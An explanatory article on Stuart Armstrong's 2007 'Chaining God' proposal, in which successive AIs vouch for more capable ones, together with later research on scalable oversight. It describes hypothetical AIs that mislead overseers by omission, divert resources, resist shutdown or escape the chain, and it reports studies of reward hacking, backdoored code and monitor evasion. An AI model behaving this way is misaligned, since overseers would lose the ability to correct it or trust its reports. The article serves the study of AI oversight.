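# "Chaining God": Stuart Armstrong's 2007 essay on trusting superhuman AI

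## What is "Chaining God", and what problem did it address?

"Chaining God: A Qualitative Approach to AI, Trust and Moral Systems" is an unpublished 2007 essay by Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who later worked on AI safety at the University of Oxford. It proposes a way for humans to guide an artificial intelligence far more capable than themselves. A chain of increasingly intelligent AIs connects the humans to the most capable AI, which Armstrong calls the GodAI. Each AI in the chain checks whether the one above it deserves trust, and people need to understand only the lowest one.

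A later bibliography dates the manuscript to 20 October 2007. On 11 March 2008, Armstrong posted a message titled *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008) to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and other far-future technology. He described the paper as recently finished and begged for comments, especially material for section 7, which lists the ways the paper could be wrong.

Armstrong also presented the idea at a seminar in Oxford. The undated abstract describes Armstrong as a senior researcher at InhibOx, a drug-discovery company in the city. This suggests that the seminar took place before September 2011, when Armstrong became a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI was an Oxford research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study big-picture questions about civilisation.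 It had already published a technical report by Armstrong in 2010, so Armstrong's connection with FHI began somewhat before the fellowship. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that members had discussed existential risk from AI for years, but that it became a major focus only after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI grew too large. When Armstrong wrote "Chaining God", much of the argument about superhuman AI still took place on mailing lists and in self-published essays.

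The manuscript is hard to obtain today. An account of it has to rest on Armstrong's two short summaries, the SL4 message and the seminar abstract, and on a second-hand description by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, in *AGI Chaining*, an entry on the wiki of the AI Alignment Forum. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

### The danger of a fixed goal

Armstrong was joining an argument about seed AI, a first, limited AI able to improve itself repeatedly. Its programmers could understand the version they wrote, but after enough rounds of self-improvement, human abilities would become "drastically insufficient" for this, as Alex_Altair wrote in an early version of the wiki entry *AGI Chaining*. People therefore seemed to need to decide what they wanted from the eventual superhuman system near the start, while they still understood the AI they were working on.

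People who worked on this problem hoped for what they called Friendly AI, a superhuman AI whose goals make it safe and good for humanity. The best known of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided the work into three tasks. Engineers would have to ensure that an AI that rewrites its own code keeps the same goal through every rewrite, choose something nice for it to do, and frame the goal in a way that does not automatically wipe out the human species. Yudkowsky thought the third task was the hardest.

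Armstrong gives two examples of how the framing can go wrong. Suppose programmers train an AI to make humans smile. While the AI is weak, it may only be able to produce smiles by pleasing people, so the training looks like a success. A vastly stronger AI with the same goal might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, because those satisfy what it learned. An AI that works for presses of a reward button could also fill the solar system, with ever-larger representations of its total reward. Both AIs kept the same goals throughout rather than turning against anyone. Those goals always differed slightly from what their makers intended, but the difference hardly mattered until the AIs had the power to act on it.

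Keeping the goal stable does not protect against this. Yudkowsky lists building an AI with a perfectly stable goal among the ways to wipe out humanity, if its builders cannot tell whether the goal does what they think it does.

### A wish and an extrapolated wish

In his message to SL4, Armstrong rejects in half a sentence the "single wish", the simplest way to give an AI a goal, which is to tell it what one wants. Yudkowsky had already explained the problem with wishes through an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A genie that gives him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. He advises anyone who finds a genie's bottle to lock it away unless the genie attends to volition.

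In the two-box example, Fred's decision differs from his volition because he lacks a single fact. The gap is far greater if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and someone asks him what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. He would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. People who make one wish to a superhuman AI are in much the same position, and they may get no chance to take it back.

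Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, was Yudkowsky's answer. Programmers would give the AI a procedure for working out what humanity would wish for under better conditions, and the AI would act on the result. Under those conditions people would know more, as Fred does once he learns where the diamond is. They would also think faster. After another week's thought, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way and prefer it. People would also be more like the people they wish they were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says he must stop Steve from hurting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Finally, people would have "grown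 up farther together", so the procedure has to model how they would influence one another as well as how each would develop.

The word "coherent" refers to combining the wishes of many people. The AI acts where their extrapolated wishes strongly agree, and the strength and clarity of those wishes matter as well as the numbers. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, confused one among 60%. Blocking an outcome takes less agreement than bringing one about. Yudkowsky uses cheesecake as an example. If our distant future selves would probably value it hugely, for reasons we cannot follow, the AI should perhaps not fill our lives with cheesecake now, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young Friendly AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself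 or shuts down.

This is much more careful than a wish. Armstrong nevertheless held that CEV would not be enough to build a Friendly AI, and in the seminar abstract he described the existing approaches as a group as "either probably impossible or insanely dangerous". Neither summary gives the argument against CEV in detail, but both charges might apply to it. The procedure requires an AI to predict how billions of people would change and affect one another. Yudkowsky concedes that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, though he adds that individual volition is no easier and asks only for those predictions that are possible. On the danger, he points out that labelling a program as extrapolating someone's volition does not make it do so. Someone could give the same label to a program that pictures Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. A real error would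 be much harder to spot. Some correct extrapolations would be incomprehensible to the people whose wishes they were, so those people would have trouble telling a correct result from a faulty one.

### From friendliness to trust

In his abstract, Armstrong proposes to go step by step, replacing the hard problem of friendliness with "the somewhat easier problem of trust". He adds that other precautions can easily be built onto this approach. To establish that an AI is friendly, people would have to know what a good outcome for humanity is, state it in a form that a machine can pursue, and confirm that a mind beyond their understanding is pursuing it. Neither summary defines trust, but the role Armstrong gives the GodAI indicates that people must be able to rely on what it tells them about itself and about the consequences of its goals. This still requires knowing a great deal about the GodAI,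 and the chain of lesser intelligences is meant to provide that knowledge.

The arrangement depends on Armstrong's claim that people are clueless at predicting the consequences of certain decisions but skilled at judging whether those consequences are sound. So the GodAI would work out what would probably follow from a particular moral system, and humans would decide whether they could accept the result. Suppose the moral system tells the AI to minimise suffering. Most people would approve of the phrase. If the GodAI then reported that it would keep the whole population under sedation, most people would refuse, and they would have learned something about what they want. With a single wish, humans would have to make the prediction themselves.

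Humans must first be able to trust the AI's forecasts, because their verdict on a false forecast would be worthless. Honesty alone would not make the AI friendly, since it could truthfully describe a future that nobody wants. Friendliness is supposed to emerge from honest forecasts and human judgements together, through what Armstrong expected to be a very complicated series of exchanges.

Yudkowsky's example of Fred gives some support to the claim about human judgement. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, and he could not design an AI, yet he would not want anyone to build one that covered the solar system in paperclips. This suggests that judging is easier than designing. But Yudkowsky also imagines a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred orders it to stop arguing. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between doing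 this and shooting Fred. If living people make the final decisions, those decisions will reflect their impatience and prejudices, which CEV was meant to filter out.

Among humans, Yudkowsky accepts a rule much closer to Armstrong's. He holds that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to genies. Armstrong's procedure in effect applies the rule for friends to the GodAI. Which approach seems safer depends largely on whether one is more afraid of bad human judgement or of an extrapolation that no human can check.

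Armstrong acknowledged the procedure's drawbacks. He called it political, because its result depends on the decisions humans make along the way and on how they make them. He also called it imperfect, because it aims for a "suitably great" outcome that does not kill anyone rather than the single best one. In return, he claimed, it was robust and would not fail catastrophically if the top AI turned out to have limited intelligence. The seminar abstract goes further and offers the approach as a way of solving the eternal philosophical problem of what sort of world we want to see in the end. That seems too strong, because by Armstrong's own account, people who followed the procedure in different ways could arrive at different worlds.

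According to the SL4 message, the essay assumes that self-improving AI is possible, and that the resulting machines will be far beyond what humans can imagine but will have a basic understanding of humans and human language. The proposal depends on that understanding, because the GodAI must describe futures in words people can follow and grasp their objections. This is a fairly modest assumption, since an AI can understand people without caring about them. Armstrong does not assume that the GodAI will be honest. As TerminalAwareness and colleagues describe it, the proposal also requires a first AI simple enough for humans to understand and trust directly, and another such AI every time they have to start again. Armstrong also expects humans to bring "open and imaginative minds" to futures unlike anything they know.

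## How was the chain of AIs meant to work?

The chain starts with an AI that people can check for themselves. Once they trust it, it checks an AI slightly more capable than itself, which checks the next, and so on up to the GodAI. Armstrong conceded to the SL4 list that the idea of limited humans guiding a supremely intelligent AI "seems ridiculous". The chain was meant to avoid this problem, because no member has to judge a mind far beyond its own.

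What people would do at the bottom of the chain depends on the kind of AI there. The wiki editors, TerminalAwareness and colleagues, first described it as a mildly superhuman intelligence with which people can still have a meaningful conversation, and in a later version as a seed AI simple enough for people to understand. Engineers might be able to read every line of a simple seed AI's code but learn little from talking to it, so people would mostly trust their own inspection. A mildly superhuman AI might explain itself well even though nobody could follow its code, so people would have to rely partly on its answers.

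Each link also builds the one above it. According to the same early versions of the essay, an AI in the chain improves only a copy of itself and leaves the original unchanged. This is the main difference from a seed AI that rewrites its own code. After fifty rewrites, only the latest version of a seed AI is still running, and whatever its programmers knew about the first may no longer be true of it. The chain keeps every earlier version, so people can go on talking to the one they understand.

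Joshua Fox's *A review of proposals toward safe AI* (2011) compares the chain with Yudkowsky's idea of a self-improving machine that verifies that its next stage has the same goals. Fox adds that Armstrong's levels all stay active at once, so they can keep verifying. A single inspection would not be enough, because the GodAI would go on learning and meeting situations that its builder had not thought of. The lower links also have to stay for communication. In the wiki's first version, an AI that has produced a successor remains at its own level so that it can talk to its human creators. Presumably each link would restate what it learns from above in terms that the link below can follow.

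That version also mentions a rule that the top of the chain may not act until the bottom agrees. The editors later removed this remark, so it may have been their own reading rather than part of Armstrong's design. The rule does fit the rest of the proposal, in which people make the decisions and the GodAI only provides forecasts.

As a further check, Armstrong has the AI examine its own trustworthiness at each step. This wouldn't catch a dishonest AI, which would vouch for itself. But it could help if an honest AI has made a mistake, or notices that its goals have shifted in a way the link below it has missed.

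The chain works only if each step is small. TerminalAwareness and colleagues report that each new AI would be only a limited improvement on the last, so that its creator could understand it. Suppose, for illustration, that capability were a single number and that each link could understand an AI up to twice as capable as itself. Ten links would then lead from humans to an AI about a thousand times as capable as they are. If each link could understand an AI at most 20% more capable than itself, reaching the same level would take 38 links. Intelligence isn't really a single number, but smaller steps do mean a longer chain, and every extra link takes time to build and check.

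### How people would choose the GodAI's moral system

If the chain works perfectly, people can believe what the GodAI tells them. They still have to decide what it should do, by judging its forecasts of where different moral systems would lead.

Armstrong relied here on a "lack of symmetry" in human abilities: people judge consequences much better than they predict them. For example, few people buying a house from an architect's drawings could tell that the kitchen will be dark all winter. But if they saw a picture of that kitchen in January, most would know at once whether they could live with it. The GodAI would similarly show people what a whole society would be like.

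The buyers in the comparison need the picture to be accurate and to show the right room. A full forecast of a society's future would be far too long for anyone to read, so the GodAI would have to choose what to include. It could mislead people without saying anything false, by leaving out the part they would have refused. The links below it in the chain would therefore have to check what it omits as well as what it reports.

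### An invented example

Suppose a country wants an AI to run its health service, and its citizens propose a rule that money should go wherever it will add the most years of healthy life. (This example is not Armstrong's.) The chain has three links. Link 1 is slightly more capable than the engineers who examined it and decided to trust it. Link 1 built and checked Link 2, and Link 2 built and checked Link 3, which is the GodAI in this example.

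The rule sounds good to most people. Link 3 works out the rule's effects on millions of patients over thirty years and predicts that average life expectancy would rise by two years. It also predicts that hospitals would almost stop replacing the hips of people over eighty, because a fifty-year-old gets more years of use from the same operation. Many rural clinics would close, since a doctor there sees fewer patients for the same salary. A cancer patient who uses a wheelchair would wait behind one who does not, because the rule counts each year lived in a wheelchair as less than fully healthy.

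None of the engineers could reproduce this forecast, but Link 2 can follow it because it is nearly as capable as Link 3. Link 2 looks for errors in the reasoning and for anything missing from the summary that people would want to know. It then explains its findings to Link 1, which checks whether they make sense and explains them to the engineers. The citizens get a few pages they can understand and some reason to believe them.

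The citizens argue about the hips, but almost all of them are appalled by the treatment of the woman in the wheelchair. They change the rule so that a year of life counts the same whoever lives it, and they add that everyone must live within an hour of a clinic. Link 3 makes a new forecast and the other links check it. In this forecast, life expectancy rises by only eighteen months, and people in the cities wait longer for expensive operations. After several more rounds, the citizens agree on a version that few of them had in mind at the start. If they had given the AI their first rule as a single wish, they would have discovered how it treated people in wheelchairs only after it affected real patients.

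The citizens don't have to check the forecast themselves, and Link 3 doesn't choose the rule. The exchanges would be longer in practice, because a real moral system would cover far more than health care and the GodAI would be much further from human understanding than Link 3 is.

### What people would do if a link failed

TerminalAwareness and colleagues list five ways in which the chain could go wrong, and say what people could do about the first four.

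An AI at any level might declare itself untrustworthy, or something else might accuse it. In the health service, Link 2 might report that Link 3 had deliberately left the rural closures out of its summary. People would then instruct the chain to gather diagnostic information and start again from scratch, discarding Links 1 and 2 as well. The wiki editors don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that Link 2 built Link 3 and vouched for it, and Link 1 vouched for Link 2, so a dishonest Link 3 casts doubt on both. The diagnostic information might keep the next attempt from failing in the same way. Since an accusation is enough to trigger a restart, a false alarm could waste years of work.

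A chain might also pass its integrity checks and then behave badly. Suppose every link approves of Link 3, and human auditors later discover that it has been diverting hospital money to buy itself more computers. People would again start from scratch, because what an AI does counts for more than what the checks found. Someone outside the chain therefore has to watch how the AI behaves in the world. The editors mention no diagnostic stage in this case, and a chain that has just approved Link 3 would not be the best choice to investigate it.

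People can start again only if they can turn the chain off. If Link 3 objects to being shut down but cannot resist, for example, the engineers can still cut its power. If the chain refuses to be shut down and can prevent it, people are "in trouble" and can only try to negotiate and hope for the best. In an earlier version of the entry, they would instead work with the chain's learning systems, perhaps by trying to teach it better behaviour.

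The chain might fail repeatedly, or an AI at some level might report that the chain slows it down too much for further progress. People would at least have done some safe research by then. They could accept the limitation and stop there, which in the health service might mean making do with Link 2's forecasts. Or they could accept an AI that they cannot trust. This would defeat the purpose of the chain, and they should be especially wary of doing it on the word of an AI that wants to be free of the chain.

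If the chain breaks invisibly, there is no response, because the responses to other failures all begin with somebody noticing that something is wrong. The editors conclude that in this case "we're probably doomed". The chain could break this way without any of the lower links lying. Link 2 might misunderstand Link 3 and pass on a faulty forecast. Link 1 would find nothing wrong with Link 2's explanation, and the citizens would vote for a rule without knowing its real effects.

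### The price and the advantages

The editors call the chain a very conservative approach with a large opportunity cost, meaning that people would give up much of what a faster or bolder design might bring them. Supervision at every level would slow development, and restarts would slow it further. If the chain broke at the thirtieth link, the team would have to start again from a seed AI rather than from the twenty-ninth link.

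The result would also probably be far from the best possible future, since the chain would learn only from present human values. Coherent extrapolated volition was meant to look beyond those values. The difference could be enormous, because if people in 1800 had built a chain, the GodAI would have presented its forecasts to a world where many of the people with a say thought slavery was acceptable.

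But present values can change. The citizens in the health service changed their rule when they saw what it would do. The procedure gives people better information but doesn't stop them from using it badly. A slaveholder who read an honest description of the next fifty years might have changed his mind, or he might equally have asked the GodAI how to make slavery last.

Armstrong accepted that this made the outcome political. The health service could have ended up with a different rule if a panel of doctors had decided instead of the whole population, or if people had voted as soon as they heard about the two extra years of life.

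In return, people would get a procedure that Armstrong thought "rather suited" to a top AI of limited intelligence, though he did not explain why in his message. The structure of the chain suggests a reason. If Link 3 could not be built, Link 2 would top the chain. Its forecasts would be cruder, but Link 1 could still check them and the citizens could still refuse what they disliked. By contrast, an AI given a single wish might grant it even if it was too limited to foresee the side effects.

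Armstrong also called the procedure robust, but didn't say against what. He can hardly have meant every kind of failure, given what the wiki editors report about an invisible break. The word applies better to failures that people notice while they can still shut the chain down, because they lose time but can try again.

The editors report that Armstrong considered the chain a simple way to create Friendly AI, though he listed several ways it might never work. He thought people could add extra precautions, but he named none in his seminar abstract. An off switch that the AIs cannot reach would be an obvious candidate, because people can start again only if they can shut the chain down.

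## Can trust pass up a chain of AIs?

Armstrong's chain relies on a kind of argument called induction. Mathematicians use it to prove that a statement holds for every whole number by proving it for 1, then proving that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. Here, the assumptions are that the lowest AI is trustworthy and that every trustworthy AI can correctly judge whether the AI just above it is trustworthy too. So if Link 1 approves Link 2, people can trust Link 2, and if Link 2 approves Link 3, they can trust Link 3, and so on up to the GodAI, however long the chain is. Armstrong's summaries don't state the argument this formally, but something like it has to be true if people are to believe a GodAI they cannot examine.

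To be trustworthy, each link has to be honest, judge other minds well, and build a successor with both qualities. Honesty isn't enough because an honest link can still misjudge its successor. Approving a bad successor is worse than rejecting a good one, since a wrong rejection wastes time on a restart, but after a wrong approval nothing above that point deserves trust.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a 2015 survey of proposals for making AGI safe, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy object that the chain seems to replace the problem of building one safe AI with a version that involves many AIs and may be harder. They doubt that a trustworthy AI at the bottom of the chain is any easier to build than a trustworthy superintelligence. Further up, an AI might be unable to assess a smarter one accurately, or communication might break down somewhere along the chain.

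They add that Armstrong "admits that there are several problems", but they don't specify which. The list of failures that TerminalAwareness and colleagues took from the essay suggests he conceded that the chain could fail through misjudgement and probably through broken communication. A chain that passes its checks and then behaves badly must contain an error of judgement, and either fault could cause an invisible break. (Sotala also edited that list, so the two accounts are not fully independent.) Neither the list nor Armstrong's own summaries includes an admission that the bottom link might be as hard to build as a superintelligence, or that the chain multiplies the original problem. He reportedly considered the chain a simple way to create Friendly AI, so he may well have rejected both points.

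### The first link

A flaw like that of the smile-producing AI is hardest to see when an AI is weak, so people who examine a weak first link may miss it.

On the other hand, the first link only has to tell the truth and judge one other AI. It does not need a goal that would be safe in the hands of a superintelligence. People can ask it thousands of questions to which they already know the answers, and switch it off if it fails. They could not safely do this with a superintelligence. The first link is probably easier to build than a safe superintelligence, but people must still solve a hard problem before the chain can begin.

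Sotala and Yampolskiy reach a similar view of all proposals for AIs to watch over other AIs. They think this helps only if the watchers' goals are compatible with human ones, so these proposals are ways to use an AI with good goals rather than alternatives to building one.

### Judging a slightly smarter AI

The best reply to the worry about misjudgement is that it is easier to judge someone slightly more capable than you than someone far more capable. A good secondary-school pupil cannot check a professor's proof, but could probably check a first-year undergraduate's, given time and a patient explanation. The undergraduate could do the same with a graduate student's proof. In Armstrong's chain, each link only has to judge one slightly more capable than itself.

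But the undergraduate wants the pupil to find any mistakes, whereas a dishonest AI would want the AI below it in the chain to miss them. Even a small advantage in intelligence might be enough to hide them. The reply works only if an AI can both follow a slightly smarter AI's reasoning and detect its dishonesty.

Proving that a successor can be trusted is difficult even when it is honest and no smarter than its maker. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies AIs that approve the construction of very similar AIs, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove from certain axioms that an action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. The AI cannot examine all its successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee. In this setting, as LessWrong's *Tiling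 Agents* explains, it must prove that whatever the successor concludes will be true. Because the two AIs share their axioms, the first would have to prove that its own proofs are always reliable. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that if such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement would therefore prove false ones too. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. They found technical ways to avoid it, but said that these only partly resolved the underlying puzzles. The obstacle blocks the most obvious way to make Armstrong's induction certain, but it does not refute him, because the links in his chain could rely on strong evidence instead of proof.

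### How errors accumulate

Without proof, each link has some chance of being wrong. Suppose, for example, that a chain has ten links, and each independently has a 95% chance of judging correctly. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each link is 99% reliable, the chance rises to about 90%. For the whole chain to be 99% reliable, each link must be about 99.9% reliable.

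Such figures would be hard to establish. To be reasonably confident that a judge errs less than 1% of the time, people would need about 300 test cases without a mistake. They could perhaps assemble these for the first link, using AIs whose honesty they had already established, but they would not know the right answers for links higher up the chain.

Adding links makes each gap smaller but creates more chances for error. If each of 38 links is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them hold falls to about 68%. Getting back to 90% would require the smaller gaps to cut each link's error rate from 1% to about a quarter of that. Extra links help only if the error rate per link falls faster than the number of links rises.

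Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out when this happens. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable AI that tries to get past it. Each has an Elo rating, a measure of skill used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

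In their model, an AI's rating at a particular game rises linearly with its general capability, except at the ends of the scale. Below some level it cannot really play, and above another it gains nothing from being smarter, as when it already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Engels and colleagues model successive oversight by dividing the capability gap between the first overseer and the final AI into equal steps. The AI supervised at one step becomes the overseer at the next. The chance of overall success is the product of the chances at every step, which makes this a version of Armstrong's induction with probabilities in place of certainty.

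The outcome depends heavily on who would win if both sides were equally capable. The table applies their formula to a capability gap of 1,000 points, assuming that each extra point of capability adds one rating point for either side. The figures are illustrative.

| Overseer's rating advantage at equal capability | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0.004% |
| 400 points | 3% | 25% | 19% |
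| 800 points | 24% | 86% | 84% |

If the sides are evenly matched, even a tiny step is little better than a coin toss, and a longer chain only adds more chances to fail. With a 400-point advantage, five steps do far better than one, but ten do worse than five. Small gaps therefore help Armstrong's chain only if, for AIs of the same ability, catching a dishonest AI is easier than escaping detection as one.

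To see how real systems compare, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, a party game, five players try to identify a hidden opponent among them. In Debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge chooses between them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the code. In Wargames, a monitor tries to contain the AI of a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens.

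They used the ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point capability gap with the best number of steps. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so that result is worse than it looks. The estimated success rates fell further as the final AI grew stronger.

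These rates are far too low for anything like a GodAI, but they don't apply directly to Armstrong's chain. His links build the AIs they judge and could examine them at length before giving them any power, which should make judging them easier. The games also tested only single steps, between models that the researchers had instructed to play their parts. Engels and colleagues multiplied the results to estimate how a chain would perform, and they acknowledge that real steps might depend on one another, which could increase or reduce errors.

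More encouragingly for Armstrong, greater capability helped the overseers more than their opponents in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, so in such games the higher links in the chain might do better than the lower ones. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the opponents more, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working flaw. Once a flaw worked, a stronger model was no more likely to get it past the inspector.

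The links would also have to keep checking the GodAI for as long as it runs. Engels and colleagues consider this kind of repeated oversight, where each round carries a risk of permanently losing control. If that risk were 1% a year, the chance of still having control would fall to half after about 69 years, so a chain that has to last for centuries would need a much lower risk.

### Flaws that every link shares

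Each of these calculations assumes that errors at different links are independent, which is unlikely in Armstrong's design. Each link produces its successor by improving a copy of itself, so it may copy its blind spots too. It then inspects the successor with those same blind spots. A link that is good at judging unrelated AIs could therefore be much worse at judging its own successor.

Shared flaws can nevertheless make the whole chain more likely to hold. Suppose Link 1 has a 5% chance of having a mistaken idea of honesty, every later link inherits that mistake if it exists, and nothing else can go wrong. All ten links then hold 95% of the time, compared with 60% in the earlier calculation. But in the other 5% of cases, every check gives a reassuring result and all the links agree. One of the lower links that Armstrong keeps running might notice an independent error, but none would notice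 a flaw they all share, so the break in the chain would go undetected.

Studies of existing language models give some reason for concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when both were individually accurate, and when they shared a developer or an architecture. Successive AIs in Armstrong's chain would probably be accurate and share both a developer and an architecture.

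*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and early results suggested that switching to a different architecture might not be enough to reverse it. Both studies compared answers to questions rather than judgements about whether another AI is honest, so their results can't be used to estimate the chain's failure rate. But they make independent errors a poor starting assumption, especially for the most capable AIs in the chain.

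Separate teams could build the links by different methods. That would reduce the risk of copied flaws, but Link 1 would then have to judge an AI it had not designed and might understand less well. People would trust Link 1's verdict on Link 2 partly because Link 2 is a modest improvement on something Link 1 knows thoroughly.

Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss an alternative from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in which many AIs of roughly equal intelligence police one another. No AI has to judge a much smarter one, at least at the start. But the arrangement still fails if most of the AIs share a flaw, and they might unite against humans instead of against one that misbehaves.

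### Recent experiments with weaker judges

A judge that performs well at first can become unreliable if developers train a stronger AI to satisfy it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with difficult mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on rewards from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answers and did not change. The model in training began slightly below its judge's level and soon overtook it.

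The model had only the judge's verdicts to guide it, and its rewards kept rising even after its accuracy had begun to fall. The researchers could see the fall because they had the correct answers. In a field where nobody knows the answers, the rising rewards would have looked like progress.

Kenton and colleagues then gave the stronger model a second role as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received a higher reward when the judge agreed. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model directly for correct answers. An even weaker judge became unreliable sooner, but an extra round of argument made up for it.

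In early trials without a cap on the length of its critiques, the critic won almost every case, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers think this kind of training probably corrupts the judge unless developers restrict the players.

The experiment suggests that if Link 1 in Armstrong's chain uses its own test of honesty to train Link 2, Link 2 may learn to pass the test without becoming honest. Link 1 would therefore need a separate test that played no part in the training. It might also use a second AI as capable as Link 2 to look for faults, though one that shared Link 2's flaws would be of limited use.

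Other work also finds that help from stronger models can improve a weak judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems. In every pairing, the debaters solved more problems than their judges. But cooperation may help the weakest judges more than debate does. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two stronger models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the cooperative format, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

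These figures come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, so they may not hold generally. They suggest that people at the bottom of the chain might find an agreed explanation easier to check than an argument. But an agreed explanation would also be more dangerous if both advisers made the same mistake.

### What happens when AIs teach larger ones

The experiments that ran whole chains tested whether skill passes upward, not trust. They follow an OpenAI study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which a GPT-4-level model learned from the answers of a GPT-2-level model and became considerably better than its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proposes that this happens when a training resource is too scarce for the stronger model to learn the teacher's errors but plentiful enough for it to learn the correct pattern.

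Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, built a chain of increasingly large models that solved chess puzzles. They trained a filter to predict from each teacher's internal activity which of its answers were correct. The next model learned only from the answers the filter rated highest, then became the teacher. The largest model solved 48.2% of the test puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest one. Without the filter, the chain's advantage shrank to one percentage point.

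The filter's "trust" score estimates whether an answer is right, not whether the AI that gave it is honest. Training the filter also required puzzles with known solutions, and the filter worked less well on a different kind of task. For Armstrong's purposes, people would need to train it on AIs they already knew to be honest or dishonest, then hope that what it learned still applied to much smarter ones.

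In mathematics, *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from the intermediate steps. The researchers trained their smallest model with rewards for correct answers, then had each model teach a larger one. The largest model peaked at 76.8% at the end of a full chain, compared with 77.7% when the smallest model taught it directly. Every chain they tried did slightly worse than direct teaching, and longer chains tended to do worse than shorter ones.

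A better model was not always a better teacher. The second model in the chain scored 53.0% and the first scored 39.8%, yet the third model learned slightly less from the second than from the first. The same could be true of judgement, so people could not assume that Link 2 judges better than Link 1 because it is more intelligent. Bao and colleagues also warn that such chains may amplify the effects of a teacher's biases and unsafe habits even while test scores improve.

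The test problems in these chains resembled the ones used in training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that when they differ, a strong model often performs worse than the weak models that taught it. This matters for Armstrong because the GodAI would forecast societies unlike any that people or the lower links had seen. Jeon and colleagues got much better results by combining several weak teachers and learning which of them to rely on. Using several judges at each level of the chain could help in a similar way, provided the judges did not all make the same mistakes.

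## How does the essay relate to Armstrong's later work on Oracles and corrigibility?

After 2007, Armstrong kept working on two problems that the chain raises: how to get truthful forecasts from an AI far more intelligent than its users, and how to make sure they can still switch it off. In the essay, people find out whether an AI is honest by having other AIs check it. In most of the later papers, Armstrong instead assumes that an AI will mislead people if it gains by doing so, and looks for ways to remove that incentive. The themes overlap a good deal, but there is little evidence that the essay led to the later work.

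### Oracle AI

An Oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (*Minds and Machines*, 2012). They discussed ways to confine an Oracle, restrict its communication and shape its goals. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

The GodAI is much like an Oracle while people are choosing its moral system, because it makes predictions and they make the decisions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also want precautions to continue as the AI's intelligence rises, as the precautions in the chain do. But once people have chosen a moral system, the GodAI is free to act on it, whereas an Oracle only answers questions.

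Two of the paper's recommendations conflict with the chain. Armstrong and his co-authors rule out long, undirected conversations with an Oracle, but the essay relies on a long, complicated series of exchanges. In the health service example, every new round of forecasts would give a manipulative Link 3 another chance to influence the citizens and teach it which arguments work on them.

The three authors also see no security gain in a separate AI that interprets the Oracle's answers. Interpreting is one of the main jobs of the chain's lower links. An interpreter able to catch a deceptive Oracle would presumably have to be almost as intelligent, and people would then need a reason to trust the interpreter. The rest of the chain is meant to supply that reason, so the objection applies less to a whole chain than to a single interpreter. Even so, it suggests that by 2012 Armstrong expected less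 from layers of AIs.
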